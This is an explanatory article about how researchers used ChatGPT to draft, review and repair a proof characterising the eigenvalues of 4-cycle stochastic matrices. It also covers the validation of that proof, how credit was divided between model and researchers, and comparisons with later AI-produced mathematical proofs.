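The theorem also answers a question about chains in continuous time, such as a molecule that passes through a fixed cycle of chemical states. Each state j has a rate r_j instead of a probability. In a very short time h, a chain in state j moves on with probability about r_j h. An eigenvalue −d + iω of the matrix of rates corresponds to an oscillation that shrinks like e^(−dt) and has angular frequency ω. Verbeken and Ginis ask how small the largest rate can be if the chain must have a given eigenvalue of this kind.

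Suppose that no rate exceeds c. Setting each waiting probability to 1 − r_j/c turns the problem into the one already solved, with

λ = 1 + (−d + iω)/c.

As c decreases, λ moves away from 1 along a fixed ray. The smallest possible c puts λ at the farthest point of the region on that ray. If ω is greater than d cot(π/n), the ray never enters the region, and no choice of rates works.

For three states, take d = 1 and ω = 1/2. The farthest point lies on the circle (a + 1)² + b² = 1, and substituting λ = 1 + (−1 + i/2)/c gives

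3c² − 4c + 5/4 = 0.

The solutions are 5/6 and 1/2. Starting from 1, the ray first meets the circle at c = 5/6, so 5/6 is the smallest possible bound. The rates 1/3, 5/6 and 5/6 achieve it. For every n, the construction sets all the rates, or all but one, to the smallest bound.

If the chain may also step backwards, a bound of 2/3 on the total rate of leaving each state is enough. Verbeken and Ginis use a forward rate of about 0.622 and a backward rate of about 0.045 at every state. No three-state chain can work with a smaller bound, because its eigenvalues must be 0 and −1 ± i/2. These add up to −2, so the three total leaving rates add up to 2 and the largest is at least 2/3. Forbidding backward steps therefore raises the smallest possible bound by a quarter.

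### Jensen's inequality with backward steps

Physicists had reached a related result in May 2026 while studying how much driving force a biochemical clock needs. Kolchinsky, Ohga and Ito (2026), in *Cycle affinity and winding localize eigenvalues of Markov generators*, consider continuous-time chains that can also move backwards. For a ring, they define the affinity 𝒜 as the sum of log(forward rate/backward rate) over all its links. It measures how strongly the chain prefers one direction. They prove that

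ω/d ≤ tanh(𝒜/2n) cot(πk/n),

where k is again the number of turns that the eigenvector makes per lap, or n minus that number if this is smaller. Their proof writes the affinity as a sum of values of a convex function and applies Jensen's inequality. Several of their proofs, they report, came with assistance from ChatGPT Pro.

If backward steps are impossible, the affinity is infinite and the factor tanh(𝒜/2n) becomes 1. The inequality then becomes M ≥ π/2 + πk/n, the condition that gives the straight edges. For four states, this condition is a + b ≤ 1.

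That inequality doesn't give the one-loop curves. Kolchinsky and colleagues have another inequality that involves the largest leaving rate, but for a four-state ring it implies only b ≤ 1 + a. The point 0.05 + 0.5i satisfies both inequalities, although no 4-cycle matrix has this eigenvalue. In the three-state example, their bounds would allow a largest leaving rate of 3/4, while a one-way ring needs 5/6. Their theorem covers many more chains and gives only necessary conditions, so these gaps do not contradict it. They saw large empty areas in their numerical tests and expect that sharper bounds are possible.

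### Extensions and later work

The method also works for some chains that aren't simple rings. Verbeken and Ginis split part of a ring into two parallel routes of equal length. If corresponding states on the two routes have equal waiting probabilities, the nonreal eigenvalues fill the same region as for a single ring. If the waiting probabilities differ, the characteristic equation contains a sum of two products, one for each route. The angle of this sum can't be found by adding angles, so the convexity argument no longer applies directly.

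In a later paper, *The Eigenvalue Region of a Family of Markov Chains with Randomness*, Verbeken and Ginis (2026) study chains for which this method is unsuitable. These chains have two rows of q states, and only the last state in each row has more than one possible next state. Verbeken and Ginis cite the result for rings as a related case but use a different criterion, based on weighted averages of the powers of λ.

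Their four-state example complements the Ran–Teng region because its nonreal eigenvalues all have a ≤ 0, while those of a 4-cycle matrix have a ≥ 0. The two families share only the nonreal eigenvalues i and −i. The example's eigenvalues also reach the two curved arcs of K4 left of the imaginary axis.

In a later paper on eigenvalue regions, *Spectra of stochastic matrices with a Toeplitz interior*, Verbeken and Ginis (2026) ask how many rows of a matrix must vary freely before its family reaches the whole Karpelevich region. This work does not build on the ring, and it cites neither ring paper. As of early December 2026, nobody outside the Brussels group appears to have published a paper that uses or corrects the four-state theorem.

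## How the proof was drafted, checked and repaired

Nobody outside VUB seems to have published a line-by-line check of the four-state proof, so most of the evidence about how it was checked comes from the authors' own record. Verbeken and colleagues made that record unusually full by publishing links to seven ChatGPT conversations (Transcripts 1 to 7) and printing four successive drafts of the proof (Versions A to D). The drafts show when many of the errors appeared and disappeared, though the record has gaps at the beginning and in the middle.

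### The seven conversations

The project began when Verbeken and colleagues were casually trying out ChatGPT-5.1 (Thinking) on problems from their own field, and its approach to the conjecture started to look workable. They did not systematically keep these early chats, so they later reran the opening prompts with ChatGPT-5.2 (Thinking). These reruns are Transcripts 1 and 2. Transcripts 3 to 7 are original conversations with ChatGPT-5.2.

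The reruns probably took place after the researchers had a complete proof. Each transcript link contains an identifier that seems to begin with the time the link was created. If so, the researchers created the links to Transcripts 3 to 7 within 73 seconds of each other on 29 January 2026, and the links to the two reruns on 17 February, four days before they posted the process paper. The January links include Transcript 7, which produced Version D. The reruns are therefore evidence of how ChatGPT-5.2 answers the opening prompts, but they don't show what ChatGPT-5.1 originally proposed.

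| Transcript | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (rerun) | Ran and Teng's paper, the theorem to prove, and a pointer to Dmitriev and Dynkin's method | an outline of the proof, with some algebra checks in ChatGPT's Python tool |
| 2 (rerun) | a request for a "hypercritical" review of the outline | the gap in the majorization step |
| 3 | Version A | a list of gaps: quadrants of angles, Lemma 2, missing algebra |
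| 4 | not described | Version C |
| 5 | an expanded draft of Lemma 4 | missing sign and branch conditions, and confirmation of the identity for \|λ\|⁶ − N |
| 6 | a draft of the proof, in a fresh session | the same quadrant and Lemma 2 problems, and support for the repair |
| 7 | a request for a step-by-step rewrite | Version D |

Four of the seven conversations are reviews. The transcripts don't seem to be numbered in the order of the work, because Transcript 6 supports a repair that Verbeken and colleagues place in Version B, while Transcript 4 produced Version C. No transcript on the list covers the writing of Version A or Version B, or a review of Version D.

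The theorem in the opening prompt allowed a waiting probability of 1, which all four drafts exclude. The theorem is true either way. If one state never moves on, the right side of the product equation is 0, so the eigenvalues are the four waiting probabilities, which are all real. Verbeken and Ginis later proved that, for rings of every length, including such matrices adds no nonreal eigenvalues.

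### The four drafts

Version A is five pages long and already has the structure of the final argument: the angles, the convex function F, the two cases for the largest value of Ψ, and Lemma 4. It also seems to have been assembled from pieces. For example, it refers to Lemmas 2.1, 6.2 and 7.1, although its own lemmas are numbered 1 to 4.

Version B corrects those references and tidies the notation, but its mathematics is the same as Version A's. It does not include the promised repair of Lemma 2. Perhaps Verbeken and colleagues printed a different draft from the one they describe.

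Version C is six pages long and uneven. Its first nine sections are more careful than anything in Version A, but the last four are much more compressed. The heading of section 10 describes Lemmas 2 and 3 as "proved in full", but each proof takes only a few lines. In section 11 the equation numbers jump from 11.1 to 11.25 and then to 11.39, which suggests that somebody, or the model, shortened a longer text. This would explain why Verbeken and colleagues call Version C the first draft to deal with every point critical to the proof's correctness, although the printed version gives several of them only a phrase.

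Version D is thirteen pages long. The model wrote it from a draft the researchers supplied, and the text still refers to a formula "announced as (11.25) in the draft". Version D restores most of what Version C leaves out and breaks Lemma 4 into seven steps.

Version D is headed "Final version", but Vagenende and colleagues changed it considerably before posting the proof on 7 May, eleven weeks after the process paper. They shortened the calculations, added a proposition on real eigenvalues and replaced the construction for interior points with one that uses star-convexity, which Vagenende, Verbeken and Guerry had studied in a 2025 paper on stochastic matrices. The posted text also contains traces of Dutch. It has "Ran en Teng" in one place and "we become b² > 3a²" in another, probably from *bekomen*, the Dutch for "obtain". A language model is unlikely to make these mistakes, so people seem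 to have rewritten at least part of the text.

### Generating, refereeing and repairing

One hidden gap can invalidate a whole proof, and a proof can't be tested by running it, as code can. Verbeken and colleagues therefore treated everything the model wrote as a candidate that needed checking. They settled into a loop of generating a proof or a step with the model, reviewing it for missing conditions, and repairing only the part at fault.

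Lemma 2 went through this loop. The review in Transcript 3 and the fresh session in Transcript 6 both listed it as a problem. The repair narrowed the range of the fourth angle and left the rest of the proof unchanged.

When a review found a gap, the researchers often gave it to several separate sessions and compared the answers. They rejected repairs that introduced unstated cases or skipped too much algebra to be checked. They adopted a repair if they could check it independently or if independent sessions agreed on it. Sessions with the same model can make the same mistake, so agreement between them doesn't guarantee that a repair is correct. The researchers advise others to be stricter and accept only repairs "that you can verify locally". The list of transcripts doesn't identify any rejected repairs, so outsiders cannot judge how often the sessions disagreed or how often they agreed on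 something false.

From time to time, the researchers also pasted the current draft into a fresh session, where the model had not already defended the argument, and asked only for a list of gaps. This helped while the draft still had major gaps. After that, repeated requests for a hypercritical review mostly produced complaints about style and sometimes objections to correct steps. Verbeken and colleagues concluded that such reviews are useful at checkpoints but shouldn't continue indefinitely. A review that finds no serious gaps is also weak evidence that none remain, since the model produces objections either way.

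Their third habit was to keep numbered drafts and recheck the later steps after each repair. They had noticed that a rewrite could fix one step and damage another, for example by changing the notation or dropping a condition on a sign. The printed texts show how well this worked:

| Fault | A | B | C | D | Posted proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converse of the product equation missing | yes | yes | – | – | – |
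| Reversed inequality in Lemma 2 | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| False reason for an upper limit in Lemma 2 | – | – | – | yes | – |
| Arctan formula that fails for obtuse angles | – | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Incomplete proof that one-loop matrices reach the whole left curve | – | – | yes | yes | yes |
| F called convex beyond M | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The case a = 1/6 left out of Lemma 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

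The posted proof contains four of these seven faults. Rewriting introduced three of the seven that were not in Version A, and two of those three remain. None of the seven makes the theorem false.

None of the faults that survived breaks anything later in the proof. Rechecking the steps that depend on a statement will find an error that causes a problem later, but it easily misses a false statement that no other step uses.

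### Lamport-style proofs

The researchers often asked the model for a Lamport-style proof to show what each step depended on. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed this format in a 1995 article, *How to Write a Proof*. The writer of such a proof numbers every step and states which assumptions and earlier steps justify it. If a step needs a longer justification, the writer gives it in numbered substeps, so readers can choose how much detail to follow.

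In the format, the part of Lemma 4 that turns a condition on angles into one on tangents starts with the assumptions 0 < a < 1, b > 0 and b² > 3a², and the definition θ = arctan(b/(1 − a)).

1. The angle m is between π/3 and π/2. Reason: a is positive, and tan m = b/a is greater than √3.
2. The angle 3m is between π and 3π/2. Reason: step 1.
3. The angle π + θ is between π and 3π/2. Reason: b/(1 − a) is positive.
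4. 3m > π + θ holds exactly when tan 3m > b/(1 − a). Reason: steps 2 and 3, because the tangent increases between π and 3π/2 and tan(π + θ) = b/(1 − a).

If a later rewrite drops the assumption b² > 3a², step 1 is no longer justified. Steps 2 and 4 depend on step 1, so all three need rechecking, but step 3 is unaffected. In an ordinary paragraph, the assumption might be half a page away from the tangent, and a reader could easily miss the connection. The format also lets a person or a new session check step 4 after reading only steps 2 and 3.

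Version D follows Lamport's format only loosely. It divides the longer proofs into numbered steps and often names the equation it relies on, but it has no nested levels and leaves the reader to work out some dependencies. The format also doesn't guarantee that the reasons are correct. The explicit reason Version D gives for the upper limit in Lemma 2 is false, and the same line compares (2π − m)/3 with itself, which looks like a leftover from editing that nobody read closely.

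### Who validated the proof

Verbeken and colleagues report that Brecht Verbeken constructed the proof with ChatGPT-5.1 and ChatGPT-5.2, then reviewed and validated the final version with Brando Vagenende and Marie-Anne Guerry. So only two of the three validators, Vagenende and Guerry, had not constructed the proof themselves. Andres Algaba drafted the process paper with Verbeken, and Vincent Ginis helped conceive the study and revise the paper.

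All three were well qualified, having already published together on the eigenvalue regions of other families of stochastic matrices. But Verbeken and colleagues don't say how the three divided the checking, how long it took, or whether each worked through every step. They say only that most of the human time went into signs, branches of angles, endpoints and long expansions. In VUB's press statement, Algaba calls human verification the new bottleneck, now that a model can produce candidate proofs quickly.

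It isn't entirely clear which text they validated. In February, the final version was presumably Version D, which contains the false reason in Lemma 2. The posted proof no longer has it, so somebody removed it between February and May. The same revision left the arctan formula in place and introduced a few small errors. For example, the proposition on real eigenvalues is true, but its proof obtains the eigenvalue 1 from a matrix whose four waiting probabilities are all 1, and the paper's definition excludes such a matrix.

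The validation makes it very likely that the main argument is sound. Three specialists accepted it, the remaining slips have short repairs, and the later proof for rings of every length confirms everything except Lemma 4, which also follows quickly from the identity for |λ|⁶ − N. The validation is much weaker evidence for the individual sentences, several of which are wrong. The validators had a stake in the result and had followed the proof as it improved from draft to draft, and readers in that position tend to see what a sentence is supposed to mean rather than what is written.

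The researchers also had no finished proof to compare theirs with, only Ran and Teng's numerical evidence and the known families of matrices on the edges. In First Proof, a test of AI systems on research mathematics, an examiner knows at least one correct argument because, according to Nature, ten researchers each contributed a question they had already solved but not yet published.

Journal review would add a check by someone with no stake in the proof, though referees also miss small errors. Neither the process paper nor the proof paper seems to have appeared in a journal by early December 2026. Verbeken and Ginis still cited the four-state proof as a preprint on 13 September. Seven months without a journal version doesn't suggest a problem in this field. For example, an earlier paper by Vagenende, Verbeken and Guerry, on monotone stochastic matrices, was posted as a preprint in February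 2025 and published in the *Electronic Journal of Linear Algebra* in 2026.

### What a proof assistant would guarantee

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean, Coq and Isabelle are the best known. The user defines the objects, states the theorem and supplies a proof in which each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks every step and rejects any that breaks the rules, whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

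If a proof passes, the theorem is as certain as the kernel is reliable. Verbeken and colleagues note that this still requires a small amount of trust, since people have found bugs in such kernels. The kernel also does not check whether the formal theorem is the one its author intended, so a person still has to read the definitions and the statement. This would be quick for the four-state theorem, whose statement is a single sentence with three inequalities. After checking that sentence and the definitions behind it, a reader could skip the thirteen pages of Version D.

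Verbeken and colleagues did not attempt a formal proof. They considered it beyond the scope of a case study because it would have meant encoding the optimization over angles, the convexity and majorization arguments and a great deal of algebra with inequalities. They also wanted to produce a conventional proof for human readers, together with the chats that led to it.

Verbeken and Ginis's tetrahedron argument would now make part of this work easier. It uses only the definition of convexity, so a formal version could omit Karamata's inequality.

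Lean would not have accepted the posted proof. Its mathematical library has to give every expression a value, and by convention it sets both y/0 and log 0 to 0. At x + t = 0, the arctan formula would then give an angle of 0 instead of 90°, so the angle would not decrease continuously as claimed. The claim that F is convex from 0 to π would also fail, because F grows without bound on the way to M but would have a finite value at M. The author would have to correct both claims before continuing, even if the rest of the proof barely depended on them. The author would also have to supply the missing reasons, such as why the ray from 1 through an interior point meets the left curve.

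### Steps that suit computer algebra

Verbeken and colleagues found that checking expansions and the conditions on inequalities took the most time. They recommend leaving such work to computer algebra systems and certified inequality checkers, which can help even without a formal proof.

The identity |λ|⁶ − N = |λ − 1|²G is the simplest case. Both sides are polynomials in a and b², so a computer algebra system can expand their difference and confirm that it is zero. Arithmetic would also be enough. The two sides have degree at most 6 in a and at most 3 in b², so they are identical if they agree at all 28 combinations of seven values of a and four values of b². At a = 1 and b² = 1, for example, both sides equal 10. Another 27 such calculations would complete the proof of the identity.

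One kind of certified checker proves inequalities with interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges guaranteed to contain the true values. It divides a region into small boxes and confirms the inequality on each one. In Lemma 4 this would fail near a = 0, because the two squares in the last comparison differ by only 256a⁶. At a = 0.01, both squares are about 0.88, and they differ by less than 0.0000000003. The difference shrinks to 0 as a approaches 0, so no finite set of boxes would be enough, and the proof near a = 0 needs exact algebra.

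Real quantifier elimination provides such algebra. It replaces a statement of the form "there are real numbers such that these polynomial conditions hold" with polynomial conditions on the remaining variables. In their October paper on matrices with a Toeplitz interior, Verbeken and Ginis use it to show that a computer can decide whether a given number with algebraic real and imaginary parts is an eigenvalue of some matrix in their family.

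The same reasoning applies to 4-cycle matrices. The theorem concerns six real numbers (a, b and the four waiting probabilities) connected by polynomial conditions, so a computer could in principle settle the Ran–Teng conjecture without using angles. But the running time of quantifier elimination can grow enormously with the number of variables, and Verbeken and colleagues don't report trying this method. The main polynomial claim in Lemma 4, that N is positive whenever b > 0, 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 and G ≤ 0, would be far easier to check this way because it has only two variables.

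None of this would have caught the arctan error. A computer algebra system can confirm that the tangent of the angle is y/(x + t), which is true wherever x + t is not 0. The mistake is in choosing the angle from its tangent, and someone has to notice that more than one angle has that tangent.

For their later October paper, Verbeken and Ginis of the Brussels group used OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, to write and run code for numerical checks. They also used discussions with GPT-6 Astra to close gaps in the proofs. They don't mention using a proof assistant.

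### Two proofs with Lean versions

On 4 January 2026, the same month as most of the shared links, a related model, GPT-5.2 Pro, produced a proof for problem 728 on a list of questions posed by Paul Erdős, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*. That proof did get a formal version, which a second AI system, Aristotle, then wrote in Lean.

Nobody has to search a formal proof for a wrong quadrant or a missing sign, but someone still has to decide whether the formal theorem answers the original question. This mattered for the Erdős problem because the proof was for a tightened version of it. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that this version stayed true to what Erdős had asked, and that the AI tools had solved it "more or less autonomously" after some initial feedback. Ran and Teng stated their question precisely, so the doubtful part of their case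 is the argument.

A second example, from matrix theory, shows that readers of a Lean version can have to trust more than the statement. *An independent proof of the even-dimensional S-matrix inequality* (2026) concerns invertible matrices without negative entries. Its Lean version starts from an arbitrary matrix of this kind and covers the new argument, but it assumes a lemma from an earlier paper by Frankel and Urschel that nobody has formalized. If that lemma were wrong, the Lean check would still pass. The paper reports that the assumption was compared with the published lemma, down to the constants and indices, but this was ordinary human-style checking.

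The same proof also relies on a large calculation. Lean's kernel verified that a successful run of the checking program implies the inequalities the argument needs. The run used Lean's compiler, which is faster than the kernel but requires trusting much more software. A separate Python program repeated the calculation as a further check.

The four-state theorem doesn't rely on a large calculation or a difficult earlier theorem. To accept a Lean proof of it, a reader would only have to trust Lean's kernel and standard library, and check a formal statement short enough to read in a minute.

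## What the model contributed and what the researchers contributed

VUB gives ChatGPT much more credit for the proof in its press statement than the researchers do in either of their papers. VUB announced that the model could "independently solve" a mathematical problem and had developed most of the proof's structure "with minimal human intervention". In the process paper, Verbeken and colleagues write that Brecht Verbeken "co-constructed" the proof with ChatGPT's assistance. In the proof paper, Vagenende and colleagues acknowledge only "partial assistance" from a language model.

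VUB called human experts essential, but only for checking the argument and closing its last gaps. According to the process paper, the researchers also chose the problem at the start, gave the model the theorem to prove, explained what Karpelevich's theorem implies about the right edge, and pointed the model towards Dmitriev and Dynkin's method. None of this is in the press statement, so a reader could easily think that the model received an open question and worked out how to answer it on its own.

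### From "one of the first" to "a first"

News sites repeated the claim that the model had worked independently, and some strengthened it. SciTechDaily reported that ChatGPT had solved the problem "on its own", and Adrien, in *A first* on the website Techno-Science, wrote that the model had "autonomously solved" it. VUB had called its laboratory "one of the first" to demonstrate that a commercial model can do this. Roya News' *ChatGPT Solves Previously Unproven Geometry Problem* (2026) changed this to "the first evidence" and described the problem, which is about matrices, as one about geometry.

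VUB's description of the proof as "one of the first" is fair. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Johannes Schmitt had already reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human input. GPT-5.2 Pro had also proved a version of Erdős problem 728 seven weeks before the process paper appeared.

All three outlets repeated that people had to check the proof. None reported that the researchers had supplied the theorem and the method, a fact journalists would have had to learn from the process paper. One SciTechDaily reader asked how seven chats and four drafts could count as solving the problem "on its own". The number of chats is a poor measure of independence because it doesn't distinguish prompts that contain the decisive idea from prompts that only ask the model to check the algebra.

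### Who supplied which part of the proof

The opening prompt gave ChatGPT the theorem to prove, so ChatGPT did not have to find the statement itself. The theorem already contained most of the answer, including the inequalities a ≥ 0, a + b ≤ 1 and G ≥ 0 and the matrices that produce each edge of the region. The polynomial G and the one-loop matrices came from Ran and Teng. The researchers added that 4-cycle matrices reach the whole right edge of K4, which let them replace a one-way conjecture with a complete description of the region.

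In their discussion, however, Verbeken and colleagues credit the model with supplying the "characterization theorem" early on. This contradicts their account of the opening prompt and their list of contributions, which counts the target theorem among the human ones. They also write that they gave the model Ran and Teng's article and explained their observation about the right edge, and that this "resulted in" the theorem, which may explain the slip. ChatGPT-5.1 may have put the theorem into words in one of the early chats they did not keep. Even then, its content would have come from Ran and Teng and from the researchers.

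It is harder to tell whether the model or the researchers chose the method. In one place, Verbeken and colleagues write that they steered the model towards Dmitriev and Dynkin's method and then asked for a strategy. In the next subsection, the model proposes a plan based on angles, and they mention a prompt that "drew on our knowledge of the classical literature" only after that. They also write that they took the project seriously because of the approach ChatGPT suggested. ChatGPT-5.1 may therefore have proposed the angles without a hint, or it may have suggested something else that looked promising.

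The reruns in Transcripts 1 and 2 can't settle this, since the researchers already knew by then that the approach worked. They also say they "reconstructed" the early prompts, so the wording may differ from the original. Someone who has seen the finished proof knows which hints matter and can easily put too many into a reconstructed prompt. The reruns do show that ChatGPT-5.2 could turn the theorem and a pointer to the method into a workable outline.

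A fairer test would start many fresh chats in three groups and count the usable outlines from each. The first group would get only Ran and Teng's article, the second would also get the theorem, and the third would also get the method. Nobody seems to have published such a test for this conjecture.

The choice of method determined the change from waiting probabilities to angles. Verbeken and colleagues list "reparameterizations" among the things the model was best at proposing, but they also describe this one as a step of the 1946 method. Fitting it to the 4-cycle still required finding the range of the angles, their total of 2π and the function F. All of this is in Version A, but none of the listed transcripts covers the writing of that version.

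The prompt also partly supplied the two extreme configurations by naming the uniform and the one-loop matrices. Convexity and majorization are part of the classical method too. But the model made a real contribution by connecting these pieces. It recognised that Jensen's inequality singles out the uniform matrices and Karamata's inequality singles out the one-loop matrices, although its first Karamata step had a gap.

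Verbeken and colleagues write that ChatGPT "produced" the factorization |λ|⁶ − N = |λ − 1|²G after some manipulation, but also that the model helped to "simplify and confirm" it. Their list of contributions mentions only the confirming. The factorization was much easier to find because the conjecture already supplied G. Anyone who suspects that G divides |λ|⁶ − N can find the other factor by polynomial division. Without G, a person or a model would have had to notice that the expression factors.

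The researchers list error detection as a human contribution, but they also credit ChatGPT with reviews that found missing conditions. Both can be true, since the researchers asked for the reviews and decided which objections to accept. They call the faulty argument in Lemma 2 "the model's original construction", so ChatGPT wrote at least that part of Version A. They don't say who thought of the repair. They wrote the expanded draft of Lemma 4 themselves.

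The researchers did most of the final work to complete the proof. ChatGPT wrote Version D, but the researchers verified the proof and revised it considerably before posting it in May.

On this evidence, ChatGPT produced a proof, with errors, of a theorem that experts had stated for it, probably using a method they had named. It did not solve the problem independently. "Minimal human intervention" could at most describe the work between the opening prompts and Version A, which is also the most poorly documented part.

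### Was the proof original?

Verbeken and colleagues list novelty among the limitations of their study. They write that the strategy stayed within a classical template, and that the model mainly contributed by assembling that template and adapting it to 4-cycle matrices. Vincent Ginis, one of the paper's authors, sounded more ambitious in the press statement. He said people often think the creativity of such systems cannot go beyond "reformulations of their training data", and he was glad the work could help "dispel that misconception".

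The claim about the template requires only that the main tools predate the project, and Dmitriev and Dynkin's method and the two inequalities all do.

Whether Ginis is right depends on what counts as a reformulation. If it means repeating or paraphrasing an existing proof, then a single new proof refutes the view he criticises, provided that the model wrote a substantial part of it. No proof of the conjecture was available to copy. Lemma 4, for example, concerns the polynomial G from Ran and Teng's 2024 article, so it can't have been copied from the classical literature. Under this definition, the two claims are compatible and Ginis is probably right.

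But many people who call language models unoriginal accept that a model can combine known methods and fit them to a new problem. They doubt that it can find a method of its own. The Ran–Teng proof is not evidence against that view, because the method was in the published literature and, at least in the rerun, in the prompt. Human mathematicians also often adapt known methods. Verbeken and Ginis adapted the same template to prove their theorem for longer rings, and it would be odd to call their result a rephrasing.

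The researchers gave the model a goal and an approach, but the model still had to work out most of the steps. A SciTechDaily reader compared the case to Plato's dialogue with an uneducated slave boy, who arrives at a mathematical result because his questioner leads him there. The comparison fits the opening prompts, but it overstates the researchers' role in the proof as a whole, because Plato's questioner suggests nearly every step.

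Another proof from 2026 is much better evidence against the broader view. Liam Price, a 23-year-old without advanced training in mathematics, used a ChatGPT Pro subscription to solve Erdős problem 1196. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, the model used a method "no human had thought of". Nature reported that the strategy, unlike those of other AI solutions, surprised specialists. Price had little expertise to steer the model with, so the idea is very unlikely to have been his. The Brussels researchers' expertise makes it harder to tell what the model contributed to their proof.

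### How later proofs compare

OpenAI's own researchers were still assisting their models when the process paper appeared. One day earlier, OpenAI had published *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presented an internal model's attempts at the ten First Proof problems. OpenAI thought at least five were likely to be correct, but the work had involved some manual interaction with the model. By May, another internal model had disproved a famous conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI reported that outside mathematicians checked that proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

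The cycle double cover conjecture allows a closer comparison because OpenAI published the whole prompt. It states that if removing any single link from a network never splits a connected part, the network has a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice. The conjecture had been open for about fifty years. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved it in just under an hour with 64 subagents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*.

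Here too, people supplied the exact statement. In OpenAI's *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”*, they even told the model to assume a complete proof exists. They listed about a dozen broad kinds of approach, including "flow formulations" and "algebraic viewpoints", and asked for variety rather than prescribing a method.

The proof in OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* is about as classical as the Ran–Teng proof. It reduces the problem to networks in which three links meet at every point. By a known theorem about flows, each link can carry a label of three binary digits, not all 0, so that the labels at each point cancel. The new step replaces each label with a pair of three-digit binary strings, chosen so that every string occurs twice or not at all at each point. The links whose pairs contain a given string then form separate loops, and every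 link belongs to the loops of exactly two strings. Linear algebra shows that such pairs always exist. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes the result as requiring surprisingly few new ideas.

The bigger change was in who managed the work. Much of OpenAI's prompt automates what the Brussels researchers did by hand:

- They gave the same gap to several separate chats. The prompt tells the main agent to keep the others independent by hiding the currently favoured approach from most of them.
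- They asked for hypercritical reviews. The prompt requires adversarial agents to check every candidate proof for a list of specific mistakes.
- They rejected repairs that skipped too much algebra. The prompt tells the main agent to demand concrete lemmas and to reject "vague optimism".

People still designed this loop of generating, refereeing and repairing, but the model ran it. OpenAI attributes the proof entirely to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and the write-up to Codex, its coding agent. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of the prompt was meant to make the model put in enough effort.

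In August, an internal version of OpenAI's next model, Astra, solved ten problems on whose main questions there had been no progress for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent such sums on without success.

Two months later, the company did publish a figure for attempted problems. On 6 October it released results on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. By contrast, the company's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars, according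 to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that about 4,000 problems were attempted. Of the 372 with results, 63 per cent had full solutions, or roughly 6 per cent of all those attempted. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so for nearly all the others, outsiders can't check whether the prompt contained hints. A single prompt can contain a lot of help, as the one that included the Ran–Teng theorem did. Still, it's hard to believe that OpenAI's staff wrote expert hints for 4,000 problems.

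### Did vibe-proving advance as fast as AI coding?

In March, VUB asked whether vibe-proving would develop over the coming year as quickly as AI-assisted programming had, from a tool to almost autonomous generation. At OpenAI, that change took less than seven months. In *How OpenAI Beat Math*, Palazzolo compared the anxiety mathematicians were likely to feel after the October release with what software engineers had felt for months.

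The low success rate is weaker evidence against this answer than it might seem, because these were open problems and one solution is valuable even if many other attempts fail, as long as someone can tell which attempts succeeded. Andres Algaba of the Brussels group had predicted in the press statement that language models would help with verification too. Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of the results had complete Lean proofs by 10 October. By then OpenAI had also withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, so some checking still happened after publication.

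The process paper, however, was about what individual researchers can do with an ordinary subscription, and for them the change has been smaller. The October results came from a model that OpenAI had not yet released. Price's proof shows that a subscriber can sometimes get a new idea from a model with very little guidance. The Brussels researchers have kept a larger role and report that they developed the general argument for longer rings themselves.
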